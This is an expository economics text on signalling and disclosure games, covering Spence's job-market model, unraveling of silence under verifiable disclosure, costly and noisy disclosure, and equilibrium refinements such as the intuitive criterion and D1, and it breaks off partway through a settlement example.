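# Unraveling arguments in persuasion and signalling games

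## What does a receiver believe after a message nobody was expected to send?

In a sender-receiver game, the sender knows something that the receiver would like to know. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver sees it and then takes an action that matters to both. In their survey *Signalling*, Kreps and Sobel (1994) give examples such as job applicants who point to their schooling, car owners who offer a warranty and plaintiffs who hold out for a high settlement. Biologists have applied nearly the same mathematics to birdsong and deer antlers.

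Persuasion and signalling games tend to have many equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently, and much of the theory concerns how to choose among them. An unraveling argument starts from an equilibrium in which several kinds of sender use the same message, and shows that some of them would rather switch to another. When they switch, the receiver changes what it infers about the senders who still use the old message. Senders who had been content with that message then do worse by sending it, and they switch too. To follow the argument, one has to know what the receiver believes after each message, including messages that no sender chooses in the equilibrium.

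### The game and its equilibria

Chance draws the sender's type t, which stands for whatever the sender privately knows, such as a worker's ability or a car's quality. Both players know the probability π(t) of each type (the prior), but only the sender learns which type was drawn. The sender picks a message m, the receiver observes m and picks an action a, and the game ends. Each player's payoff can depend on the type, the message and the action. In Kreps and Sobel's example, the sender owns a used car, which is either a lemon or a peach, and the message is an offer to cover repairs for zero to four months.

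After seeing message m, the receiver forms a belief μ(t|m), which assigns a probability to each sender type t, and chooses a best response, the action with the highest expected payoff under that belief. A sender choosing between messages therefore has to weigh how much sending each one directly reduces the sender's payoff and what the receiver will believe after seeing it.

Models differ in which messages a sender can send and how costly they are. When messages are verifiable, the car owner can show a mechanic's report or withhold it, but cannot forge one, and a buyer may then draw conclusions from silence. Messages can also be costly, like the warranty, which any owner can offer but which costs the owner of a lemon more. Game theorists call free messages cheap talk. Anyone can say that the car runs beautifully, and saying so changes nobody's payoff. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, distinguishes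 cheap talk from costly signalling, because the message does not enter the payoffs, and from verifiable information, because every type has the same messages available. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave one of the first analyses of cheap talk. The job market below is a game of costly messages.

The usual notion of equilibrium is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, for which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives three conditions:

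- Each type of sender sends a message that is best for that type, given how the receiver will respond to every message.
- After a message that some type does send, the receiver best responds to the belief that Bayes' rule yields.
- After any other message, the receiver best responds to some belief or other.

(Part of the literature speaks of sequential equilibrium instead, which in these two-move games comes to the same thing.)

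The difference between the last two conditions is easiest to see in Bayes' rule itself. If σ(m|t) is the probability that type t sends m, then

μ(t|m) = π(t) σ(m|t) / Σ π(t′) σ(m|t′),

where the sum runs over all types t′. Suppose that 30 per cent of used cars are lemons, and that every peach owner but only one lemon owner in three offers a two-month warranty. Of every hundred owners, 70 offer the warranty on a peach and 10 offer it on a lemon, and a buyer who sees the warranty should put the chance of a lemon at 10 in 80, or one in eight. Now let an owner offer four months, which nobody does under this pattern of behaviour. Every σ in the formula is zero, and the rule returns zero divided by zero.

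A message is on-path if some type sends it in equilibrium and off-path if no type does. Bayes' rule determines the receiver's beliefs after on-path messages but not after off-path ones. Off-path beliefs still matter because they affect how the receiver would respond to an off-path message, and that response is part of the reason no type sends one.

In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the receiver learns nothing and keeps the prior. In a separating equilibrium, no two types send the same message, so the receiver can identify each type. Other equilibria fall in between, with some types sharing a message while others do not, or with a type randomising.

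### A job market with two types

The field's standard example comes from Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*, and Zeng (2025), *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, still uses it with the same numbers. A worker has ability 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type), and a share p of workers are low types. Workers know their own ability. Each chooses an amount of education m ≥ 0, which costs m for the low type and m/2 for the high type. Spence counts time and psychic strain in this cost as well as money. In the model, education does not raise productivity.

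Firms see m but not ability, and they compete for the worker until the wage equals expected ability. A firm that believes the worker is the high type with probability q therefore pays (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2 = 1 + q. The wage is between 1 and 2 whatever the firm believes. The worker's payoff is the wage minus the cost of education.

Education can carry information because an extra unit costs the low type 1 and the high type only 1/2. Any wage rise just large enough to tempt the low type into another unit would therefore more than cover the high type's cost. Economists call this condition single crossing because, on a graph of education against the wage, an indifference curve for the low type and one for the high type cross at most once. Spence points out that if a unit of education cost both types the same, they would respond to any wage schedule in the same way, and no employer could tell them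 apart by their schooling.

Take separation first. In a separating equilibrium the firm recognises the low type and pays a wage of 1. Since the low type can do no worse than that with no education at all, the low type buys none. Let the high type choose education m* and earn 2. Two conditions have to hold:

- The low type must not want to imitate: 1 ≥ 2 − m*, so m* ≥ 1.
- The high type must not want to give up: 2 − m*/2 ≥ 1, so m* ≤ 2.

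Every m* from 1 to 2 satisfies both conditions, so there is a continuum of separating equilibria. (At m* = 1 the low type is indifferent, and by convention an indifferent type does not deviate.) The low type gets a payoff of 1 in all of them. The high type gets 2 − m*/2, which falls from 1.5 at m* = 1 to 1 at m* = 2, and as Spence observes, the extra schooling does not improve the sorting of workers. The equilibrium with the least education, with levels 0 and 1 and payoffs 1 and 1.5, produces the Riley outcome, named after the economist John Riley. With more than two types, the lowest type gets no education, and each higher type gets the least education that keeps the type below from imitating it.

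Now suppose both types choose zero education. The firm learns nothing about type, so it expects ability p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p and pays that amount. Neither type has spent anything on education, so each gets a payoff of 2 − p.

| | Education (low, high) | Wage (low, high) | Payoff of low type | Payoff of high type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riley outcome | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pooling at zero | 0, 0 | 2 − p, 2 − p | 2 − p | 2 − p |

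The first row does not depend on p, the share of low types. The low type always prefers the pool, because it pays 2 − p, which is more than 1. The high type prefers it only when p is below one half. If one worker in five is low, the pool pays everybody 1.8, and the high type would lose 0.3 by moving to the Riley outcome. If four in five are low, the pool pays only 1.2, and the high type does better by getting the education.

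### The beliefs that hold each equilibrium in place

Each equilibrium must also specify what the firm would believe about a worker with some other amount of education. Zeng supports both equilibria with the same off-path belief, that such a worker is certainly the low type, so the firm pays 1 for any unexpected level of schooling. Neither type then gains by deviating. In the Riley equilibrium, a low worker who deviates to m gets 1 − m instead of 1, and a high worker gets 1 − m/2 instead of 1.5. In the pooling equilibrium, a worker of either type who deviates gets less than 1 instead of 2 − p.

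This belief is harsher than it needs to be, and how much harsher depends on the equilibrium. Suppose the firm believes that a worker with off-path education m is the high type with probability q, and so pays 1 + q. The Riley equilibrium survives a deviation to some m between 0 and 1 as long as the low type does not gain, which requires 1 + q − m ≤ 1, or q ≤ m. (The condition for the high type is weaker.) Above m = 1 any belief will do, since even a wage of 2 would not make deviating worthwhile. The Riley equilibrium therefore requires the firm to be quite suspicious of workers with a little education. At m = 0.1, it can assign at most a 10 per cent chance of high ability.

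Pooling at zero education restricts the firm's beliefs less. Here the high type is more easily tempted to deviate, and stays if 1 + q − m/2 ≤ 2 − p, or q ≤ 1 − p + m/2. With p = 0.2 and m = 0.1, the firm can put the chance of high ability as high as 85 per cent. In particular, it can keep to the prior and treat the unexpected schooling as uninformative. Once m reaches 2p, the high type stays whatever the firm believes. In Spence's own version of this equilibrium, the employer keeps to the prior below some threshold of education and is certain of high ability above it. No applicant gets an education as long as the threshold is higher than 2p.

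Pessimistic beliefs can sustain pooling at a positive level of education. Suppose every worker gets the same amount m̂, and the firm believes that anyone with less is certainly of low ability. A worker who leaves the pool then does best with no education and a wage of 1. The low type stays if 2 − p − m̂ ≥ 1, or m̂ ≤ 1 − p, and the high type stays whenever the low type does. With p = 0.2, there is an equilibrium at every level up to 0.8. At 0.8, all workers earn 1.8, the low type is left with 1 and the high type with 1.4 after the cost of education, and the employer learns nothing from anyone's schooling. Every worker would be better off if nobody went to school, since the wage would still be 1.8. But a worker who skips school alone earns only 1, because the firm takes the absence of schooling as proof of low ability. Job prerequisites can therefore be stable and serve no function, as Spence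 points out.

Requiring the firm to respond optimally to some belief does narrow the set of pooling equilibria. Plain Nash equilibrium places no restriction on responses to off-path messages, so the firm could threaten to pay nothing to workers who send them, and with p = 0.2 the pool could then be as high as 1.8. Kreps and Sobel compare such threats to a threat to blow up the world. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules them out, but it still allows a receiver who "threatens with beliefs", in their phrase, by attributing every unexpected message to the worst type and acting accordingly. The same threat is available outside the labour market, wherever all types want a higher action and the receiver's action rises with the receiver's opinion of the sender. A pool then fails to be an equilibrium only if some type would rather send another message and be taken for the worst type, and a great many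 pools pass that test.

Spence thought of equilibrium as the resting point of a feedback loop in which employers hire workers, learn how productive they are, and revise their beliefs about each level of education. This loop corrects beliefs about the levels that workers choose, but employers get no data about the other levels, so even odd beliefs about them can persist. Many equilibria can therefore persist, and Spence showed that identical groups can end up in different ones. Suppose men and women have the same abilities and costs of education, and an employer can see which group an applicant belongs to. The level of education required for the high wage could still settle at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Able men would then keep 1.45 after the cost of their schooling and able women 1.05, although the employer need not be prejudiced.

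Signalling games predict rather little if the receiver may believe anything after an unexpected message. Fudenberg and He (2017) make this point in *Payoff Information and Learning in Signaling Games*, and note that applied work usually adds some further restriction to narrow the predictions. Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed several such restrictions in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*. A small change in belief can decide whether an equilibrium survives. For example, with p = 0.2, a worker might turn up with education 0.3 when everyone was expected to have none. Pooling at zero education survives if the firm puts the chance that this worker has high ability at 95 per cent or less, but not if the firm is certain of it.

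## Why does silence give away bad news when claims can be checked?

In the job market, a firm could believe anything about a worker with unexpected schooling. But if a seller shows a certificate that proves quality 4, the buyer has to believe 4, even if no one expected the certificate. So when disclosure is verifiable, the threat to think the worst of anyone who leaves the pool no longer works, and a pool of silent senders can unravel completely.

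Hart and Grossman (1980) gave a version of the result for takeovers in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*. Grossman (1981) generalised it to a seller who knows how good a product is, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Milgrom (1981) set out essentially the same argument as a game between a salesman and a buyer, in *Good News and Bad News*.

### Five qualities

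Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. The seller can either prove the quality at no cost or say nothing.

If every seller says nothing, the price is 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 can get a higher price by proving their quality, so they do. The sellers who remain silent then have an average quality of 2, so the price they receive falls to 2.

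| Sellers still silent | Price of silence | Sellers who now disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

The seller of quality 3 has no reason to disclose at first, because that seller would get 3 either way. The seller of quality 2 at first does better by staying silent. Both end up disclosing because better sellers disclose before them, which lowers what a silent seller gets. The seller of quality 1 is then indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, and buyers can identify the quality either way.

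These rounds don't have to actually take place. They show why no group of silent sellers with different qualities can persist in equilibrium. Silent sellers receive a price based on the group's average quality, but the best seller in the group is above average, so that seller would do better by disclosing. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience of the seller to reason this way. They only have to consider who would gain by saying nothing.

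Milgrom's proof starts instead from the fact that any seller can get a price equal to the true quality by proving that quality to buyers. So in equilibrium no seller gets less than that. Buyers who use Bayes' rule are right on average, so the average price equals the average quality, which is 3. No seller can get more than the true quality either, because that would push the average price above 3.

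### Vague reports

Besides proving everything or staying silent, sellers can say something true but vague. In Grossman's example, a seller labels boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may write "at least" some number on the label but may not lie. A seller with seven apples in the box would write "at least seven", because buyers will pay more for that than for "at least six". Buyers can therefore conclude that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six apples and that a box without a label is empty.

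The same reasoning covers any vague report, and silence is the vaguest. Suppose a seller proves that quality is either 2 or 5. Buyers cannot rationally pay less than 2. If they paid more than 2, the seller of quality 2 would make this report and get more than the product is worth, which Milgrom's argument has just ruled out. The price must therefore be exactly 2. In general, buyers must price a report at the lowest quality consistent with it, even if nobody makes that report in equilibrium.

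So when proof is free, scepticism is the only off-path belief that supports the equilibrium, whereas in the job market it was one of many. The argument does assume that buyers respond to reports and reason correctly about them. Milgrom points out that Nash equilibrium alone would also allow a buyer to ignore everything the salesman says, in which case the salesman may as well say nothing. He excludes this by requiring the buyer to act on whatever report arrives.

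Less sceptical buyers would stop the process early. If they kept paying 3 when a seller stayed silent, only sellers with goods worth 4 or 5 would gain by disclosing, and buyers would overpay by 1 on average for the rest. Whether people make this mistake has to be tested with experiments and market data.

Grossman chose a hard case, a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. Even in that case, a law requiring sellers to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying, as long as the other assumptions hold.

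### Where the assumptions bite

Unraveling depends on four conditions: disclosure is free and buyers can verify it; buyers know that the seller is informed; every seller wants buyers to think quality is high; and buyers are sceptical in the sense above.

The argument most obviously depends on verification. If anyone can forge the certificate for quality 5, everyone will, and buyers will learn nothing from it. But sellers don't always need to prove quality itself. Grossman considers products whose quality is too costly to describe or check, but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. Suppose a car is worth 10 if it runs and 4 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays 6 after a breakdown, so the buyer ends up with 10 either way and will pay 10 without knowing the car's quality. On average, a seller whose car breaks down one time in ten keeps 9.4, and a seller whose car breaks down half the time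 keeps 7.

Suppose a seller asks for 9 and offers no warranty. The owner of the good car would lose 0.4 by making this offer, so it must come from the owner of the bad car, which is worth no more than 7 without a warranty. The buyer should therefore refuse. Any offer that a seller prefers to the full warranty is a bad deal for the buyer, so a missing warranty reveals low quality much as a missing label does.

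Evidence can also be too coarse to reveal everything. In *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, Wu (2022) describes a worker whose degree proves skill but doesn't show whether it is in finance or accounting. The worker can state the field but can't prove it, and in the best equilibrium an accountant asks for the better finance job half the time. Wu shows that full disclosure is the only outcome if the sender can prove any true statement and always prefers a higher action, and if the receiver has diminishing marginal utility. Other economists have extended the result to senders whose preferences vary with their type, but under stronger conditions.

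The direction of preference matters because the receiver needs to know which type is the "worst". Suppose that every sender wants to look average. If all five types say nothing, the receiver's estimate is 3, which is what each of them wants, so they all stay silent. Models of market entry have a similar tension. In Darrough and Stoughton's (1990) model, which Smith summarises in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a firm wants to look valuable to investors, but good news may attract a rival. Unraveling occurs when the rival will probably enter anyway, but equilibria with some silence appear when entry is in doubt.

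### A cost of disclosure

Economists have studied the remaining two assumptions most, because dropping either one leaves some senders silent, and one can calculate which. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a fixed cost c of disclosing, such as an auditor's fee or the damage done when competitors read the disclosure.

Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that sellers below some cutoff T stay silent. Silence is then worth their average quality, T/2. A seller exactly at the cutoff who discloses gets T − c. This seller must be indifferent, so

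T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If disclosure costs c = 0.1, all sellers with quality below 0.2 stay silent. Suppose everyone starts out silent, so the price is 0.5. Sellers above 0.6 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the price for silent sellers to 0.3, and those above 0.4 disclose as well. The cutoff falls next to 0.3, then to 0.25, and approaches 0.2 without going below it. The price for silent sellers approaches 0.1. A seller of quality 0.15 would like buyers to know that the product is worth more than that, but would keep only 0.05 after paying to prove it.

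The formula holds for c below one half. At higher costs no seller discloses, because a silent seller gets 0.5 and even one with a perfect product would net less by disclosing.

The process stops when the seller at the cutoff no longer gains enough from leaving the pool to cover the cost. That gain is the gap between this seller and the average seller below the cutoff. For the uniform distribution the gap is T/2, and it shrinks as the best sellers leave the pool.

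Sellers as a group gain nothing from disclosure, because the average price is 0.5 whether or not anyone discloses. With c = 0.1, four in five sellers pay the disclosure cost, so the average seller nets 0.42. Smith notes that a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. But a firm that has already learned good news has an incentive to break that commitment.

### A sender who may know nothing

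Dye (1985) kept disclosure free but dropped the assumption that buyers know the seller is informed. The seller has evidence with probability q, and a seller without evidence cannot prove that they have none. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the model further.

An informed seller with bad news can now hide among the uninformed. Keep quality uniform, and let informed sellers below T stay silent. Silence comes from two groups: uninformed sellers, with probability 1 − q and average quality 1/2, and informed sellers below the cutoff, with probability qT and average quality T/2. The price of silence is therefore

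[(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT].

An informed seller at the cutoff can get T by disclosing and must be indifferent, so this price equals T. Multiplying out gives

qT² + 2(1 − q)T − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is T = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − q.

If q = 0.75, then s = 0.5 and the cutoff is 1/3. A quarter of all sellers are uninformed, with an average value of 1/2, and another quarter are informed but silent, with an average value of 1/6. The average across all silent sellers is therefore 1/3, which matches the cutoff. The price a silent seller gets converges quickly to this value. It starts at 0.5, falls to 0.35 once informed sellers above 0.5 have disclosed, and falls to about 0.334 once those above 0.35 have disclosed too.

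Even a small doubt about whether the seller knows the product's quality has a surprisingly large effect. At q = 0.99, the cutoff is still 1/11, so one ignorant seller in a hundred is enough to let about nine per cent of informed sellers hide their quality by staying silent. At q = 0.75, ignorant sellers' products are worth 0.5 on average but sell for 1/3, while an informed seller of quality 0.1 also gets 1/3. Silence therefore shifts money from ignorant sellers to informed sellers with low-quality products. No value is lost in this case, because disclosure is free and the average price remains 0.5.

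### When a cost fails to stop the unraveling

Two papers from 2026 show that a cost of disclosure does not always leave some sellers silent, although accounting researchers have often said that it does.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) presents a model that includes both of the models above as special cases. The sender knows the cost of disclosing, and the receiver knows only how likely each cost is. The model reduces to Verrecchia's when the cost has a single possible value, and to Dye's when the cost is zero with probability q and infinite otherwise, since having no evidence amounts to facing an infinite cost. Under other distributions, some firms can reveal bad news because their disclosure cost is low. A single cutoff would rule this out, but real earnings forecasts often do reveal bad news. The cost may also depend on the firm's value.

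If the worst possible value is counted as zero, Bertomeu and colleagues prove that a full-disclosure equilibrium exists exactly when the cost of disclosure exceeds a firm's value with probability zero. On the most pessimistic reading of silence, a silent firm is worth zero. A firm whose value exceeds its cost will therefore disclose, while a firm whose cost exceeds its value would rather stay silent. A fixed cost c fails the condition when quality is uniform between 0 and 1, because some firms are worth less than c.

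A cost that grows with quality can satisfy that condition. Suppose disclosure costs 60 per cent of a product's value, so a seller of quality x nets 0.4x. If buyers think silence means zero quality, everyone discloses. If they instead expect everyone to stay silent, a silent seller gets 0.5. Even the best seller would net only 0.4 by disclosing, so nobody does. Full disclosure and complete silence are therefore both equilibria, with the same sellers and the same costs. If the cost falls to 40 per cent, silence unravels. Sellers above 0.83 now gain by disclosing, the price for silent sellers drops to 0.42, more sellers disclose, and the process continues down to zero quality even though every seller pays to disclose.

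This has the same structure as the classic used-car market, where disclosing corresponds to keeping the car. It is also an instance of a more general result from Bertomeu and colleagues, who give conditions under which an equilibrium with some silence exists alongside one with full disclosure. Roughly, disclosure costs must vary, and for every value there must be some chance that the cost nearly equals that value.

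They also argue that the equilibrium with silence is more plausible than full disclosure, using a test that Farrell (1993) devised for cheap talk. In the 60 per cent example, suppose every seller is disclosing and sellers propose that buyers read silence as coming from all of them. Every seller would gain if buyers agreed, and the proposed reading would be correct. Full disclosure therefore fails this test whenever an equilibrium with silence exists. The strength of this argument depends on whether sellers could communicate such a proposal to a whole market.

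Even a fixed cost may fail to stop the unraveling if very bad outcomes are common enough. This again depends on the gap between the seller at the cutoff and the average below it. For the uniform distribution, the gap shrinks to zero as the cutoff falls. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and fat tails, the average below any negative cutoff is exactly 1 less than the cutoff. Disclosing at a cost of 0.9 is therefore always worthwhile, and no cutoff can hold. The opposite happens in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026), where senders pay to certify how recent their information is. Each additional period of age matters less as information gets older, so with no upper limit on age, any positive cost leaves the senders with the oldest information silent.

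Full disclosure is also possible if firms can spend money publicly without having their value verified. Bertomeu and colleagues show that firms worth too little to pay for verification could then reveal their value by spending an amount equal to it. If verification costs 0.1, a firm worth 0.05 would spend 0.05, and investors would infer its value from the expense. The firm would net zero, as it would with any other unverified expense, so this is an equilibrium. But all firms worth less than 0.2 do worse than when they stayed silent and each got 0.1. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that managers would naturally settle on this equilibrium.

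### Noise in the disclosure itself

The second paper, *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026), keeps the fixed cost but lets investors misread the report. The firm knows its value, which follows a normal distribution, but investors who receive a disclosure see that value plus random noise. Because they can't identify the firm's value exactly, a firm that is only just willing to disclose gets some credit for the better firms that also disclose.

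In the extreme case, the noise is so heavy that investors learn almost nothing from a report except that the firm made one. The gain from disclosing is then the average value of firms above the cutoff minus the average value of those below. With the cutoff at the mean, these averages are 0.80 standard deviations above and below the mean, a gap of 1.60. Every other cutoff gives a larger gap. So if disclosure costs less than 1.60 standard deviations, no cutoff can make a firm indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, and every firm discloses.

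At a higher cost there are two possible cutoffs. A cost of 2.43 equals the gain from disclosing for a firm 2 standard deviations above the mean, where only the best 2 per cent of firms disclose, and for a firm 2 below, where all but the worst 2 per cent do. If the cost rises to 3.29, the cutoffs move out to 3 above and 3 below, so disclosure becomes rarer in the first equilibrium and more common in the second. In the second, the higher cost is worth paying only if silence looks worse, which happens when fewer and weaker firms are silent.

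With moderate noise, Bertomeu and colleagues find that full disclosure is the only equilibrium below a critical disclosure cost, while above it there are exactly two equilibria, both with some silence. For example, full disclosure is the only equilibrium when the cost and the noise each equal one standard deviation of firm value. Even slight noise creates an equilibrium with nearly full disclosure at any positive cost, but that equilibrium does not exist when the noise is exactly zero.

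Because a normal distribution has no worst value, investors could always think badly enough of a silent firm that it would pay any cost to disclose. This would make full disclosure too easy to sustain, so the paper counts it as an equilibrium only if the firm at the cutoff would gain by disclosing, whatever cutoff investors assumed. If values have a lower bound, full disclosure is impossible once the cost exceeds the difference between the average value and the lowest, because a firm with the lowest value cannot gain more than that by leaving the silent pool.

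## How can an unexpected message overturn an equilibrium?

Unlike a certificate, unexpected schooling doesn't prove a worker's ability, but a firm can still consider who would have had a reason to get it. When one worker in five has low ability, pooling at zero education fails if the firm is certain that a worker with education 0.3 has high ability, and there is an argument that the firm should be certain of this.

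In this argument, the receiver treats the unexpected message as a deliberate choice. Ray (2006), in *Refinements of Sequential Equilibrium*, distinguishes unexpected moves made by mistake from those made for a purpose. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows the receiver to accept either explanation. Under forward induction, the receiver assumes a mistake only if no purpose would explain the move.

In one of Ray's examples, a multinational can stay out of a market and earn a certain 2, or enter and try to coordinate with a domestic firm on one of two arrangements. The first arrangement pays the multinational 3 and the domestic firm 1, the second pays them 1 and 3, and if the firms choose different arrangements, both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the multinational stays out because it expects the domestic firm to insist on the second arrangement. But if the multinational enters, it has given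 up 2, and only the first arrangement could make that worthwhile. A domestic firm that reasons this way will choose the first arrangement, so the multinational does better by entering than by staying out.

The same reasoning applies if the multinational can't stay out but can publicly burn one unit of money before the firms choose. Burning makes sense only if the multinational expects to earn 3, so it would secure a net payoff of 2. If the multinational doesn't burn the money, it must then expect more than 2, which can only mean 3. It therefore gets its favourite arrangement without burning any money, because it could have done so. Ray finds this "a bit disturbing".

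### Beer and quiche

The best-known signalling example is the beer-quiche game of Cho and Kreps. The sender is surly with probability 0.9 and a wimp with probability 0.1, and orders breakfast in front of a receiver, who then decides whether to start a duel. Surly senders prefer beer and wimps prefer quiche. The sender gets a payoff of 1 from having the preferred breakfast and 2 from avoiding a duel.

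| Sender's payoff | Beer, duel | Beer, no duel | Quiche, duel | Quiche, no duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Wimp | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The receiver gets a payoff of 1 for duelling with a wimp or for leaving a surly sender alone, and 0 otherwise. Duelling is therefore worthwhile only if the probability that the sender is a wimp is at least one half.

The two types cannot separate. If only wimps ordered quiche, the receiver would duel with anyone who did, and a wimp would get 1 from quiche but 2 from beer. There are two pooling equilibria, one where everybody orders beer and one where everybody orders quiche, and the receiver does not duel in either. Senders don't switch to the other breakfast because the receiver would think they were probably wimps and duel at least half the time.

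When everybody orders quiche, the belief that a beer drinker is probably a wimp is odd. A wimp gets 3 from quiche, the highest payoff in the game, and could get at most 2 from beer. A surly sender gets 2 from quiche and could get 3 from beer. Only surly senders have a reason to order beer, so the receiver should not duel with a beer drinker. Every surly sender will then switch to beer, which overturns the quiche equilibrium. When everybody orders beer, surly senders already get 3, so only a wimp could gain from switching to quiche. The receiver therefore duels with anyone who orders quiche, and the beer equilibrium survives because a wimp who switches gets 1 instead of 2.

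In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps motivate this reasoning with an imagined speech. In Wolitzky's paraphrase, the sender tells the receiver to believe that the message comes from a type that could gain by sending it, since any other type would have no reason to send it and make the speech. A surly sender who orders beer would point out that a wimp would have been better off with quiche. The speech is not a move in the game, so the receiver has to infer the argument from the choice of beer alone.

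### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps turned the speech into a test, the intuitive criterion. Take an equilibrium, and let u\*(t) be the payoff of type t in it. Let u(t, m, a) be what type t gets from sending m when the receiver responds with a. For any set S of types, BR(S, m) contains every action that is a best response to m under some belief that puts all its weight on S. The test has two steps for an off-path message m:

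1. Find the types that could do at least as well as in equilibrium if the receiver responded as favourably as any belief could justify. With T for the set of all types, these are D(m) = {t : max u(t, m, a) ≥ u\*(t)}, where the maximum is over a in BR(T, m).
2. Let the receiver believe only in types in D(m), but respond as unfavourably as such beliefs allow. The equilibrium fails if some type t in D(m) still gains, so that min u(t, m, a) > u\*(t), where the minimum is over a in BR(D(m), m).

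Economists call m equilibrium-dominated for the types outside D(m). If D(m) is empty, no type could gain by sending m, and the receiver may hold any belief about which type sent it.

Zeng points out that step 1 is a best case for the sender and step 2 a worst case. Both steps are cautious, because step 1 excludes a type only if no justifiable response would make the message worthwhile, and step 2 counts a deviation only if it benefits the sender under every remaining belief. Wolitzky adds that receivers already exclude these types after on-path messages, because a type that would lose by sending a message, whatever the response, never sends it in equilibrium. The criterion extends this restriction to messages that nobody sends. Cho and Kreps nevertheless conceded that the criterion is "not completely intuitive".

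### What it does to the job market

Suppose one worker in ten has low ability, so that pooling at zero education pays 1.9, and one worker chooses education 0.15. The highest wage the firm could justify is 2. At that wage the low type would get 1.85, which is less than 1.9, so step 1 excludes the low type. The high type would get 1.925, so step 1 does not exclude it. The firm must therefore believe that the worker has high ability and pay 2. The high type then gains 0.025 by deviating, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

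Any education level between 0.1 and 0.2 has this effect. Below 0.1 the low worker could gain as well, and above 0.2 the high worker no longer gains. When the share of low workers is p, the range runs from p to 2p, and it is never empty because each unit of education costs the high worker half as much. A pool at a positive education level fails too, with the range running from p to 2p above that level. In the wasteful pool at 0.8 with p = 0.2, a high worker could get education 1.1 and keep 1.45 instead of 1.4, while a low worker who did so would keep 0.9 instead of 1.

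The criterion also removes the separating equilibria in which high workers get more education than they need. A low worker would net less than 1 from any education above 1, even at a wage of 2, so the firm has to attribute such education to the high type. In Spence's example of two groups, where able men need 1.1 and able women 1.9, both could cut back to 1.05 and net 1.475. The Riley outcome, in which low workers get no education and high workers get 1, survives. Neither type could gain by switching to an education above 1. Both could gain from one between 0 and 1 if it brought a wage of 2, so the firm may still attribute it to the low type.

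The criterion leaves only one outcome, which doesn't depend on p. If one worker in a thousand has low ability, pooling at zero pays everyone 1.999, but the criterion still selects the outcome in which able workers get 1.5 and the others get 1. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing aspect of these results.

Both steps use the equilibrium payoff as the benchmark, as if the sender could always have it. Sobel, Stole and Zapater (1990), in *Fixed-Equilibrium Rationalizability in Signaling Games*, make this assumption explicit with a second game, in which the sender either takes the equilibrium payoff for certain or sends one of the unused messages. In the example, a worker can take 1.9 or try education 0.15. They suggest that learning could justify the assumption, since players may find out what happens on the equilibrium path before they know how others respond off it. But the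 1.9 is an average over all workers, and critics object that it would not last if the able ones chose 0.15 instead.

### Three types and D1

With more than two types, the intuitive criterion loses much of its power to rule out equilibria. Suppose workers have ability 1, 2 or 3, education m costs m divided by ability, and the first two abilities are equally common. In one equilibrium, workers of ability 1 and 2 get no education and earn 1.5, while those of ability 3 get education 3, earn 3 and keep 2 after paying for education. Workers of ability 2 would gain nothing by imitating them.

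Without workers of ability 3, the pool at zero would fail, because a worker of ability 2 could choose education 0.75, which would leave a worker of ability 1 with only 1.25 even at a wage of 2. With them, the most favourable wage rises to 3, and a worker of ability 1 would get 2.25 from the same education, so Step 1 no longer excludes ability 1. Step 1 does exclude ability 1 at higher levels of education, but a worker of ability 2 can then count only on a wage of 2, which is too low to make that education worthwhile, so the equilibrium passes.

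The criterion D1 is stricter. The receiver compares how easily each type would be tempted.

| Ability | Equilibrium payoff | Wage at which education 0.75 breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

Any wage that would make a worker of ability 1 or 3 willing to deviate would make a worker of ability 2 strictly prefer to deviate. D1 therefore requires the firm to believe that the deviating worker has ability 2 and to pay 2. A worker of ability 2 then keeps 1.625 by deviating instead of 1.5, so the equilibrium fails.

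D1 excludes type t after message m if another type t′ would strictly gain under every response that makes t at least willing to deviate. These responses include any randomisation that is optimal for the receiver under some belief. Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed the idea behind D1 along with a milder condition, divinity, under which the receiver can still give t some weight, but no more than the prior does.

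The three tests give different results in the following lawsuit. A defendant, who may or may not be negligent, offers to settle for 3 or 5. If the plaintiff refuses, the case goes to court, which costs the defendant 6. A negligent defendant also pays the plaintiff 5 in damages; otherwise the plaintiff gets nothing. In one equilibrium every defendant offers 5, because the plaintiff would take an offer of 3 as a sign of negligence and refuse it. Both types would gain from offering 3 if the plaintiff accepted, so the intuitive criterion rules out neither as the source of that offer.

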